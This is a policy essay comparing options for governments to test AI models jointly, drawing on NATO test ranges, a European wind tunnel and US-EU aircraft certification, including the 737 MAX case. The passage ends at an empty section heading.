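# Shared government testing of AI and the precedents of NATO test sites, aircraft certification and medical device audits

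## What governments can share when they test together

Governments have long tested complicated or dangerous products together. NATO members fire missiles on shared ranges, aviation authorities accept one another's aircraft certificates, and health regulators from several countries rely on the same private auditors to inspect the makers of medical devices. Since 2023 governments have also set up AI institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Ten of these bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). They already cooperate, mostly on methods, but people disagree about whether they should go further and whether any of the older arrangements would suit AI.

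Governments have reason to cooperate mainly because companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models, while people everywhere use them. Those companies are outside Britain's jurisdiction, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. A government in that position can test whatever a foreign company agrees to hand over, or it can rely on a government with more authority over the company.

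### Five things to share

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Governments that evaluate a model together could share the test site and its equipment, the test method, access to the model, the results, and the verdict. "Joint testing" can mean sharing any combination of these.

Suppose a US company has finished a model named Heron and plans to release it in six weeks. The British and Japanese institutes both want to know whether Heron could help an unskilled attacker break into a hospital's computer network.

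The site here is mostly a computing facility, with servers, a sealed imitation of a hospital network for the model to attack, and staff with security clearance. The method is the set of tasks, instructions and scoring rules. Access is the company's permission to run Heron, and it ranges from the ordinary chat window to the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. The results are the scores and the records behind them. The verdict is the decision to accept, restrict or reject the model, reached by applying a rule called the pass mark to its scores.

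Britain might instead give Japan only its test software. Japan would then have to negotiate its own access to Heron, and neither country would see the other's score. Or Britain alone might get access, test Heron and send Japan a two-page summary, which Japan could not check without the model or the test records. Or the two countries might build a facility together, test Heron side by side and agree that it completed 62 of 100 attack tasks. Even then, they could reach different decisions without either making a mistake. If Britain restricts any model that completes 70 or more tasks, and Japan any model that completes 50 or more, only Japan would restrict Heron.

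Institutes can already share testing tools without sharing their results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes use it, as do independent evaluators in the US and elsewhere. Access for evaluators doesn't guarantee useful results, either. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) reports that key companies had by then committed to giving outside evaluators access, but that it remained unclear how to make sure this produced something useful.

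The verdict is the hardest of the five to share because it depends on how much risk a country will accept, as well as on facts about the model. That tolerance determines how many attack tasks are too many. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee holds that such decisions must rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. It lists the absence of defined risk thresholds as the first gap in the UK's framework for AI safety, which means the UK does not yet have its own pass mark to share.

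### How an evaluation runs

By early 2026 the Network's members had agreed that evaluators should specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run anything, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Heron's evaluation concerns an unskilled attacker targeting a hospital, so a general quiz on computer security would be a poor choice. It would be better to use tasks that represent the stages of a real intrusion, each with a definite end point, such as a file that the model can read only after breaking into a particular machine.

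Next the testers have to set the model up to attempt the tasks. A model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a prompt (written instructions), tools such as a command line or a web browser, and scaffolding, the software that passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results. Testers also choose inference settings, which govern how the model runs, such as how much text it may produce or how random its answers are. Adjusting all this to bring out a model's full abilities is called elicitation. How much elicitation is needed depends on the question. A tester who wants to know the worst that a skilled user could do with Heron will spend weeks on it, while a tester interested in ordinary use will want a setup that ordinary users have.

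These choices can affect the result as much as the model does. Suppose Heron has a 20% chance of completing a task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is then 1 − (1 − 0.2)^10, or about 89%. An institute that allows one attempt and an institute that allows ten would publish very different success rates for the same model on the same task.

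Testers then score the results. A program can check whether the model reached the file, but a more open-ended task, such as writing a convincing fraudulent email, needs a human expert or a second AI model to mark it. Testers also read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did, because a score doesn't show why the model passed or failed. Heron may have failed a task because a tool crashed, or passed by finding a published solution online.

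The last job is to report how uncertain the result is. If the 100 tasks are a fair sample of the attacks that matter, the score of 62% has a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, and a 95% range of roughly 52% to 72%. Britain's threshold of 70% is inside that range and Japan's threshold of 50% is just outside it, so the British pass is less certain than the Japanese fail, though both are based on the same score.

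In July 2026 the Network completed its first best-practice guidance. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the subjects it covers: defining objectives, choosing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), keeping inference settings and scoring criteria comparable, improving elicitation step by step, and keeping proper logs. The guidance is for third-party evaluators (testers independent of the developer) and builds on an earlier US document.

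### What the tester needs

The most obvious requirement is computing power. A hundred tasks with ten attempts each, under three different setups, make 3,000 runs. At two hours per run, that is 6,000 hours, or about six copies of Heron working day and night until the release date. Institutes differ widely in what they can afford. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that in 2024 the British institute had around £100 million to last until 2030, while its US counterpart had $10 million and about a dozen staff. France's institute advises testers who are short of time, computing power or access to ask first which results would change a decision, and to begin with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worth running.

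Testers also need questions that the model has not seen. Models learn from text, much of it from the internet, so a leaked question can end up in the training data of a later model, which then scores well from memory. Evaluators call this contamination. Some questions are also dangerous in themselves, because a good test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon contains hints about how to make one. In a paper that AISI summarises, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, but would withhold sensitive datasets and the details of ways to defeat a model's safeguards.

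That position is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the Network's own principle that others should be able to replicate a reported result. A government can publish its general procedure, but it can share the actual questions only with partners it trusts, and each additional partner makes a leak more likely.

Finally, the tester needs the developer's cooperation. Before release, only the developer has the model, so it decides how early testing starts and which version the tester sees. Testing a version without safeguards better shows what the model could do if misused, while testing the public version better shows whether the safeguards work. The developer may also limit how many queries the tester can send or what the tester can publish. Testers can examine open-weight models without the developer's help once they are released, but by then anyone can download them, so a bad result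 comes too late to prevent that.

Independent evaluators have tried to set terms for this dependence. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks developers to work with evaluators who keep full editorial control, disclose the nature of their access, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. The letter concerns outside organisations that work inside AI companies. Payment is less of a concern for a government institute, but it needs the disclosure about access just as much, because a low score from a tester who had two days with the public version of a model is weak evidence that the model is safe.

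### The institutes and the Network

The bodies that do this work have changed names several times. Britain announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute around the time of its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November. It later became the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation AISI. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. Japan launched an institute in February 2024.

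Araujo and colleagues group the British, US and Japanese institutes together as technical government bodies that focus on safety and have no regulatory powers. The European Union's AI Office does similar technical work but also enforces the EU's AI law. This difference matters for sharing because the AI Office can attach legal consequences to a test result, whereas an institute without regulatory powers can only pass its findings to others.

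The Network began in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, where many of the strongest open-weight models are developed, is not a member. Until December 2025 the group was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes; the new name replaced "safety" with measurement and science. In the same month CAISI hosted the members in San Diego, and the UK became coordinator for 2026.

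Members do not all describe the purpose the same way. AISI writes of building trust through shared ways to understand AI systems. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) adds that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values" and will continue to advocate for US interests. So far the common ground is in methods, which the members have tried out in a few joint tests. The points of agreement they published in February 2026 cover how to run and report an evaluation. What testers should share with one another was still on their list of open questions.

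AISI has no legal power to compel a company to give it a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that changing this would take legislation, and in the meantime the institute depends on developers' goodwill. That goodwill lapsed for 17 days in the autumn of 2026 after a reported request from the White House. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached the same conclusion about the law in November 2026, writing that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release.

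On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause far more broadly, as a power for the government to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. On Smith's account, a developer could come within the bill's scope as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre uses its model. It is less clear that the clause would cover a model that nobody outside the developer uses yet. The committee published its report a month after the amendment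 and still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps.

### Four views and four disputed points

There are four broad views on what allied governments should do next. The most ambitious is that they should build and run a jointly owned test site, as they have done with missile ranges and wind tunnels. Supporters of mutual recognition want each country to accept test results or certificates from another, as aviation authorities do with aircraft. Others want private firms to do the testing under the joint supervision of several governments, as in medical device audits. Some think each country should test at home first and share only its methods.

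All of them face the same disputed questions. Institutes in different countries might not get comparable results from the same model. Outside testing could expose the developer's secrets and the tester's. Competing companies, often backed by their own governments, need some assurance that a foreign tester will treat them fairly. Even when everyone accepts the result, someone has to decide what counts as passing.

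## The case for one jointly owned test site, from NATO ranges to wind tunnels

The first argument for a jointly owned site is that it would run each test once and its members would share the cost. A thorough test of Heron would take about 6,000 hours of computing. If all ten members of the Network ran the same tests separately, they would use about 60,000 hours, and Heron's developer would have to deal with ten teams in the six weeks before release.

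Skilled staff are harder to find than computing power. To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, an institute needs people who know virology and people who know how to get the most out of a language model, all with security clearance. A small institute may hire one or two such people, while a joint site could hire a whole team. Countries other than the United States and China have talent to draw on. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025), which proposes that these countries build AI together, reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in them. However, that count includes people who have since moved to the US, and citations measure research rather than skill at testing.

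A common site would also use one method. *Britain sets AI safety standards*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, warns that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping evaluation regimes if every government develops its own standards. If one team ran the tests under the same rules, differences such as the number of attempts allowed at each task would no longer produce conflicting success rates.

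Finally, countries that could not test alone could own part of a joint site. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. The British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told reporters that many other countries then wanted to learn from AISI's work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. Countries that learn from AISI get whatever Britain decides to pass on. As part-owners of a site, they would have a vote on what it tests and could insist on seeing the results. These rights are the main advantage of a joint site over one well-funded institute testing on everyone's behalf, since such an institute would also save computing and keep to a single method.

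### Who proposes a common site for AI

Most proposals for pooling AI work do not call for a shared test site. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how the Network could grow into an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets safeguards for nuclear facilities and inspects them. National institutes would first test the leading models, then set up ways to share data and test together. Governments would use the international AI summits to turn agreed practice into common safeguards. The agency would check whether companies follow these safeguards, at first by comparing what companies publish with what independent testers find. It would eventually try out audits of data centres.

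The Network has reached the second phase of that route. It has run a few joint tests but, as of February 2026, had not agreed on what testers should share.

Belfield's agency would do much of its work on premises it doesn't own. Countries might eventually let its auditors run tests in their data centres. The national institutes could specialise, perhaps with one concentrating on biological risks and another on interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. The shared facilities in Belfield's scheme are for training models. A US-led partnership of allied governments and companies would bring the largest training runs together under heavy security. Such a partnership could easily add a common test site, because the model would already be in a facility the partners controlled.

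*Blueprint for multinational AI development* is also about building AI. It suggests that its "bridge powers" share digital infrastructure and pool pre-training, the first and most computing-intensive stage of making a model. In autumn 2026, two policy institutes argued more broadly for cooperation among middle powers, countries with substantial resources that cannot match the US or China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that these countries can preserve meaningful technological agency if they act together, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* calls for Britain to help advance their cooperation. Such a group could own a test site, but a site owned only by middle powers would have no authority over American and Chinese developers.

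### How NATO tests ammunition

An army on a joint operation needs to know that its rifles will fire an ally's cartridges. *NATO Small Arms Ammunition Interchangeability via Direct Evidence Testing* (Pellegrino and Kirkman, 2011) explains how NATO tests this. Pellegrino was then the superintendent of NATO's North American test centre, and Kirkman was its proof officer.

Two documents define the tests. A standardisation agreement, or STANAG, contains drawings of the cartridge's outer dimensions and the performance it must reach. A manual of proof and inspection covers the test methods, the equipment, the number of rounds in a sample and the criteria for accepting or rejecting it. NATO members therefore use the same test methods and the same pass mark.

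A NATO member can submit an ammunition design once it has bought or produced the ammunition and declared it safe and suitable for its own forces. Manufacturers and countries outside NATO cannot apply by themselves. The design then goes to one of two regional test centres, at Pendine in Wales or at Independence, Missouri. Staff there check the precision and penetration of the bullets, the sensitivity of the primer, and how well the rounds resist water, corrosion and extreme temperatures.

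They also fire the rounds at cold, hot and ordinary temperatures through a set of weapons that member countries use. In 2011 the set had 12 weapons from five countries. A weapon can join only if it works with every ammunition design that has already qualified. A new cartridge that works in the whole set for its calibre will therefore probably work in other allied weapons, so nobody has to test every pairing of cartridge and gun.

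When an ammunition design passes, NATO gives it a number and lets the submitting country print the NATO symbol of interchangeability on the outer packaging. NATO can withdraw this permission. Each manufacturer of the design must supply a new sample every year. If the sample fails, NATO suspends the approval of everything produced since the last successful test, and countries have to remove the symbol or keep the affected ammunition away from multinational forces. Stored ammunition goes through further tests after 10, 15 and 20 years. Ninety-seven designs from 13 countries had qualified by 2011.

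NATO's ammunition testing is the strongest precedent for a common verdict, but its regional test centres are not jointly owned. Britain funds, staffs and manages the one in Wales, and the United States does the same for the one in Missouri. A NATO group of national delegates oversees the system and decides what to do about failed production tests. It also approves national test centres after staff from the regional centres inspect them. There were ten national centres in 2011. They may check stored ammunition or try out a new design before it goes forward for qualification, while the regional centres do the qualification and production tests.

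AI institutes could copy this without building anything. AISI and CAISI could serve as the two regional centres, other countries could submit models for testing, and all members could agree on the manual. Agreeing on the manual would be the slow part, judging by NATO's experience. Members ratified the standard for 5.56 mm rifle ammunition in 1981, and the first design qualified in 1987. The gap was ten years for 12.7 mm ammunition. Work on high-velocity 40 mm grenades began in 1991, and the group was still resolving technical problems with the standard and manual 20 years later. Cartridges stay in use long enough to make this worthwhile, but AI developers often replace their leading models within a year.

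### Shared costs on the naval ranges

NATO's naval test ranges go a step further than the ammunition centres because the participating countries also pool money. Teams from the project, called FORACS (Naval Forces Sensor and Weapon Accuracy Check Sites), measure how accurately a ship's radar, sonar, compasses and other instruments locate things. A compass error of one degree shifts the apparent position of a target 20 kilometres away by about 350 metres, and the crews of two ships with different errors will disagree about where to aim.

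NATO FORACS's *NATO Naval Forces Sensor and Weapon Accuracy Check Sites* (2020), a brochure for potential users, describes a typical visit. On the first day the ship stays in dock, where the test team finds its centreline, installs reference equipment and measures errors that do not depend on movement. The ship then spends a day or two on the range, manoeuvring around targets in known positions. The team compares the bearings and distances measured by the ship's instruments with the true values, using a satellite positioning system that gives the ship's heading to 0.03 degrees. The errors appear on a screen almost immediately, so the team can repeat a bad run while the ship is still there. Preliminary results follow within 24 hours and a full report normally within 20 working days.

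Seven countries founded the project in 1974, and Canada joined 20 years later. According to NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements* (2026), the eight members share the running costs, NATO's common investment programme pays for fixed facilities, and other countries pay per test. Norway, Greece and the United States each have jurisdiction over one of the three ranges and run it under national rules on spending, purchasing and staff. A steering committee of the eight members makes the project's budget decisions. The project's Brussels office, which spent €1.6 million in 2024, provides technical direction and checks the quality of the test procedures, but has no financial authority over the ranges.

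Although the ranges have three hosts, they use the same methods, time and position references, and analysis software, so a ship can use whichever range is convenient. In October 2025 a German navy ship completed accuracy tests at the US range for the first time, according to NUWC Division Newport (2025), the US Navy centre responsible for that range. The ship was already in the US for the American navy's 250th anniversary celebrations.

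Members share much less of their results. The project keeps a library of data from all three ranges, but NATO FORACS promises never to show a country's data to anyone else. It uses the library to develop accuracy standards for each nation, so each has its own pass mark. If an AI site worked this way, Britain and Japan could test Heron with the same equipment and method, and each could make its own decision. But they would have to run the tests twice, which would defeat much of the purpose of sharing the cost. To avoid that, the owners would have to share results as well.

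The brochure offers some evidence that sharing staff saves money. A US official responsible for testing Virginia-class submarines estimates that using the FORACS team saves more than $250,000 per trial and reduces the national test team's work. The estimate is a testimonial in promotional material, with no supporting calculation. Still, it fits the argument about scarce staff better than the argument about expensive equipment.

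Two features of FORACS would be hard to reproduce for AI. First, a navy sends a ship because it wants to find errors and correct them. A Danish officer in the brochure values the tests as an outside check on the navy's own workshops and suppliers. Heron's developer might welcome similar help, but it would be less enthusiastic if a bad result could stop a product launch. Second, FORACS prefers nine to twelve months' notice, though it can often take ships sooner, and Heron is due out in six weeks.

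### A wind tunnel for competing manufacturers

The European Transonic Windtunnel (ETW) in Cologne is the closest precedent for a jointly owned site. France, Germany, Great Britain and the Netherlands designed and built it and now operate it, according to *European Transonic Windtunnel (ETW)*, an entry in the German Research Foundation's directory of research facilities. ETW is a German non-profit company founded in April 1988 under a memorandum between the four governments, according to its *Company Profile*.

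The tunnel is so elaborate because air flows differently over a small model of a wing than over the real thing. Engineers describe the flow with the Reynolds number, Re = ρvL/μ, where ρ is the density of the gas, v its speed, L the length of the wing from front to back, and μ the gas's viscosity. At the same speed and in the same air, a model one-fortieth the size of an aircraft has one-fortieth of its Reynolds number, so measurements of drag and lift can mislead the designers. Raising the speed 40 times would not help, because the flow would become supersonic. ETW uses cold, pressurised nitrogen, which is denser and less viscous than ordinary air. Its operators can vary temperature, pressure and speed independently, as NASA's *European Transonic Wind Tunnel* explains, so they can separate the effect of the Reynolds number from the effect of the wing bending under load.

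A tunnel like the European Transonic Windtunnel (ETW) takes years to build. Construction began in 1990, and the tunnel became fully operational in 1995, seven years after the founding agreement. NASA has a similar tunnel of its own, the National Transonic Facility, but it still makes sense for four neighbouring countries to build one together rather than one each.

Aircraft manufacturers, many of them competitors, pay to use the tunnel under individual testing contracts. ETW can host up to three clients at once and keep their tests and data processing completely private, according to its *Services & Systems*. All employees sign confidentiality agreements, and the designers considered security in the buildings, control systems and data systems, according to ETW's *AWATAR pushes the limits of high aspect ratio wings*. A code of conduct bars ETW and its staff from trading shares based on customers'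 unpublished information and commits the company to disclosing any conflict of interest to everyone affected.

These are a supplier's assurances to its customers, and they do not show how often anything has leaked. But ETW's brochure, *European Transonic Windtunnel*, also reports that manufacturers from all over the world use the tunnel, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected a rival to see their designs.

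The same promise would be harder to keep at an AI site. At ETW the customer orders the measurements and takes them away, and an aviation authority decides separately whether the finished aircraft is safe to fly. The governments behind the tunnel don't need to see a manufacturer's data, but those behind an AI site would want to see everything, since that would be their reason for paying. If one of them also had a national AI company to promote, separate rooms and signed agreements would do little to reassure that company's competitors.

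Even in aerospace, European countries spread their testing across several sites. The German and Dutch aerospace research centres run another joint organisation, the non-profit German-Dutch Wind Tunnels (DNW), while France's research centre, ONERA, operates its own tunnels. In October 2009, DNW, ONERA and ETW began an EU-funded project to cooperate more closely. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, DNW contributed its largest low-speed tunnel, ONERA its largest transonic tunnel and ETW its cold nitrogen tunnel, which together covered a wide range of flight conditions. This is much like the specialisation that Belfield suggests for AI institutes, and it did not require a single owner.

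### Using laboratories that already exist

NATO used existing laboratories when it set up the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), which helps start-ups develop technology with both military and civilian uses. According to NATO's *Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA)* (2025), the network has more than 200 sites, including over 180 test centres and more than 20 places that train and advise start-ups. All of them belong to universities and research centres, which applied to join through their countries' defence ministries. DIANA's *Test Centres* says start-ups receive grants and can apply for more money to cover the test centres' fees, so NATO pays for tests without owning the laboratories.

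Using existing laboratories was much quicker than building new ones. NATO leaders agreed to create DIANA in June 2021, announced the first sites a year later and opened the first competitions for start-ups in June 2023. A similar scheme for AI could give a small institute a budget for tests at AISI, a university or a private laboratory. But DIANA exists to help start-ups improve and sell their products, so each can choose whichever laboratory suits it. Governments that want to compare models would have to make sure that different laboratories got the same results, as FORACS does with its common methods and software.

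US law provides for a simpler exchange. Section 2350l of Title 10 allows the Secretary of Defense, with the agreement of the Secretary of State, to arrange for the United States and a partner to use each other's ranges for testing defence equipment. The visitor pays the direct costs of its tests. Under an AI version, the Japanese institute could book two weeks in AISI's sealed computer network, bring its own tasks and pay for its computing. Japan would get its own results on Heron if the developer let it use the model there. Neither country would need a new building or a common pass mark.

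### How well the comparison fits AI

Ammunition suits common testing because a cartridge has a fixed specification. Once a design has qualified, yearly tests check that each factory still makes it properly. An AI developer might change Heron's instructions or safeguards between the test and the release, then retrain part of the model a month later. Under the ammunition rules, each change might count as a new design. AI also has no equivalent of the cartridge's drawing, so ten governments would have to agree on risk thresholds before a joint site could issue anything like the NATO symbol. Without that agreement, the site could still measure models and leave the decisions to its members, as FORACS does for navies.

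The argument about cost is also weaker for AI than for wind tunnels. A wind tunnel can't be moved, but AISI gives its testing software away, and any institute with access to Heron can run the same tasks on rented computers or on the developer's own. The ten institutes could save the same 54,000 hours without a shared site if they trusted one another, agreed on a common method, divided the tasks and exchanged the results.

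Some parts of AI testing do resemble a wind tunnel, however. A developer that let outsiders test a copy of its weights would want the copy kept in a very secure facility, and would much rather protect one such facility than ten. Secret test questions are also safer in one place. Uplift studies, which compare how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without a model's help, need volunteers, expert supervision and sometimes a laboratory. They are too slow and expensive for every institute to repeat, and Belfield lists them among the work that institutes will probably want to coordinate. The case for joint ownership is strongest for this sort of work, and much weaker for tests that any institute can download and run in an afternoon.

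A single site would carry its own risk. If the staff configured Heron's tools badly, so that it failed tasks it could otherwise complete, all ten governments would receive the same falsely reassuring score. A second team working separately might notice the error. NATO kept two regional ammunition centres and three naval ranges, and their hosts had practical reasons for this, such as distance and deep water. Duplication also lets governments check one site against another, which is worth paying for when a mistake could lead ten countries to accept a dangerous model.

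A joint site also would not guarantee that there was anything to test. Navies own the ships they send to FORACS, and manufacturers go to ETW because the measurements help them design better aircraft. An AI developer needs a comparable reason to hand over an unreleased model. Ten governments could bargain harder than one, particularly if testing at the joint site replaced ten national tests. Developers, as Belfield points out, do not want repeated evaluations that produce the same evidence. But the United States would probably have to take part, because a joint site without American support could lose access, as AISI did in the autumn of 2026.

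For most AI tests, the ammunition centres and naval ranges are a better precedent than the wind tunnel. Governments could keep their existing institutes, agree on one manual, share the running costs and pay for a small central office to check that everyone follows the procedures. They could add a jointly owned facility for work with model weights, secret questions or dangerous biology. Countries with little money could join on terms like those of FORACS, where members share the running costs and others pay per test. Paying per test would be cheaper for an occasional user, but FORACS gives seats on its steering committee to its members, and a small country would need such a seat to have a say in which models the site tested.

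## The case for accepting another country's certificate, as with aircraft

Mutual recognition would let governments avoid most repeated testing without sharing a site, a budget or a steering committee. The United States and the European Union have a detailed agreement on how much checking one aviation authority should do before it approves an aircraft the other has certified. This arrangement failed badly once, with the Boeing 737 MAX.

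Suppose ten countries each want to evaluate six models. If they test separately, they need 10 × 6 = 60 full tests. If one country tests each model and the other nine each spend a fifth of a full test reviewing the result, each model takes the equivalent of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 full tests, and all six take 16.8. For Heron alone, which takes 6,000 hours to test once, the total falls from 60,000 hours to 16,800. A joint site would need only 6,000, but the extra 10,800 hours are spent on nine outside checks of the first team's work.

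The amount of work saved depends on how far the reviewers trust the first tester. With n countries and m models, the total work, measured in full tests, is m × [1 + (n − 1) × r], where r is the time a review takes as a share of the time for a full test. If the reviewers trust the first tester completely, r is zero and the ten countries need only six tests, one for each model. If they lose confidence and each review takes half as long as a full test, the total rises to the equivalent of 33 full tests. Much of the US-EU aviation agreement concerns how much review different projects need.

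Recognition also gives the main testing job to the government with the most authority over the company. For Heron that is the US government, which could pass a law requiring access. The developer would work in depth with one team, and fewer outsiders would handle the unreleased model. Each country could still apply its own pass mark to the results.

### Two proposals for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposed certifying whole jurisdictions instead of companies or models. A new International AI Organization would check whether a country's oversight of AI meets international standards. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those jurisdictions. The proposal borrows from existing international bodies for aviation,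 shipping and preventing money laundering.

Certifying countries would be less work than certifying models, because there are far fewer countries and their institutions change more slowly. Once the organisation had certified Japan's oversight, Britain could accept a Japanese-tested model without repeating the whole evaluation. But a competent authority can still misjudge a particular model. The import ban would also be hardest to use against the countries that matter most, since few governments could realistically shut out every product made with American AI.

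*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes a more gradual route. The report was published by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, and co-led by Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who was also one of Trager's co-authors. It recommends that countries begin by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, then gradually explore recognising one another's results. Because differences in method can change the result, countries would first agree on test conditions and on how to present results, clearly distinguishing what a model can do from the risk that remains once its safeguards are on.

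The Network has started on the first half of that route, but the second half looks distant. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries from public information. More than half had relatively stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies and sharing evaluation protocols, but fewer than 30% had them for recognising certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders.

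National rules also differ on which models they cover. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the twenty jurisdictions regulate the same subjects in similar terms but differ on nearly everything else. Seventeen of them define general-purpose AI, but only the EU and South Korea define it by a property of the model itself, with a numerical threshold. The other 15 use a written description or name the kind of content a model produces. One country's rules could therefore cover Heron while another's do not, regardless of its score.

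### How the US and the EU approve each other's aircraft

Aviation authorities start from a much stronger position, with detailed legal standards and decades of experience of each other's work. The US-EU aviation safety agreement has been in place since May 2011. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) share its working rules, the *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*. These are now in their seventh revision, and the latest amendment took effect in June 2025, according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement*.

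The authority where the manufacturer designs the aircraft certifies it first. For a Boeing aircraft this is the FAA, and for an Airbus it is EASA. The other authority then validates the design, which means deciding whether to approve it after a limited review. Each promises to treat the other's certification as if it had done the work under its own laws. How much the validating authority does depends on the project:

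| Route | Typical projects | Work for the validating authority |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Minor design changes, repair designs, standard equipment | None: it issues no approval of its own |
| Streamlined validation | Routine changes that require a new or revised certificate | It checks the paperwork and issues a certificate within 15 or 20 working days |
| Technical validation | New aircraft types, new technology, familiar technology in a novel use | It reviews selected areas under a written plan |

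In a technical validation, the validating authority's staff first get to know the design and then list the areas they want to examine. The certifying authority checks everything else on their behalf. If the validating staff want to read a particular test report, they must justify the request to their own managers. Their pilots may fly the aircraft to become familiar with it, but not to repeat the certifying authority's checks.

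The two authorities don't need identical standards. Each publishes a list of significant standards differences, which are cases where its rules require a design change, extra tests or operating limits beyond what the other's rules demand. Each also publishes a list of safety emphasis items, which are subjects it wants to examine itself, for example because the two authorities interpret a rule differently or there is a known safety problem. They try to shorten this list over time. The certifying authority then declares in writing that the aircraft meets the other's requirements. Europe can therefore keep its own standards while FAA staff confirm that a Boeing aircraft meets them.

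If the authorities disagree about what a rule means, the one whose rule it is decides. Other disputes go from the two project managers to their superiors, level by level, and finally to a board with members from both authorities. The authorities also audit a sample of the approvals they accepted without review and tell each other about important changes in their laws, staff or methods.

The weakness is that the validating authority relies on the certifying authority's description of the project. The certifying authority decides whether a change is routine. Under the current procedures, the validating authority must accept that classification for the project but can raise its doubts separately. Each authority also recognises the other's system for delegating work to manufacturers, so trusting the other authority may also mean trusting the manufacturer's own engineers.

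Before the crashes, the authorities were steadily reducing their checks on each other's approvals. A 2017 revision, meant to cut unnecessary duplication, extended automatic acceptance to all repair designs and removed the last restrictions on accepting certain equipment approvals (Aviation Today, *EASA, FAA Sign Reach Milestone in Validation Improvement Road Map*, 2017).

### How the 737 MAX passed

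Boeing applied in June 2012 to certify the 737 MAX as a new version of an aircraft that had first flown in 1967. The rules let the company keep unchanged parts under older standards and show that the changed parts, and whatever they affected, met newer ones.

One of the changes was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. Boeing first designed it for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds, where it moved the stabiliser much further. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

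Boeing's safety analysis assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move about 1.1 degrees in that time, which a pilot should have been able to counter. An international team, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), later examined the certification. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found no studies to support the official guidance behind the four-second assumption, but did find research in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected something to go wrong.

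The FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals for the aircraft to a unit of Boeing employees who acted on the regulator's behalf. JATR criticized the FAA for knowing too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, but did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use. Boeing had given separate groups within the FAA fragments of information about the system and had not consistently updated its safety documents as the design changed. The FAA's oversight office may also have had too few experienced engineers, and the team heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

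Information about MCAS also disappeared from the draft manual for flight crews. As a result, the FAA board responsible for pilot training did not fully understand the system and could not properly assess what pilots needed to learn.

EASA validated the aircraft in March 2017, the same month that the FAA certified it. Its team concentrated on the novelties that others had pointed out, including the engines, the cockpit displays and the electronically controlled wing spoilers. MCAS was not prominent among them. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), nobody had adequately highlighted it to the agency as a novel or critical function. Under the procedures, EASA was supposed to focus on new and important features, but it depended on Boeing and the FAA to identify them.

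### Two crashes and the groundings

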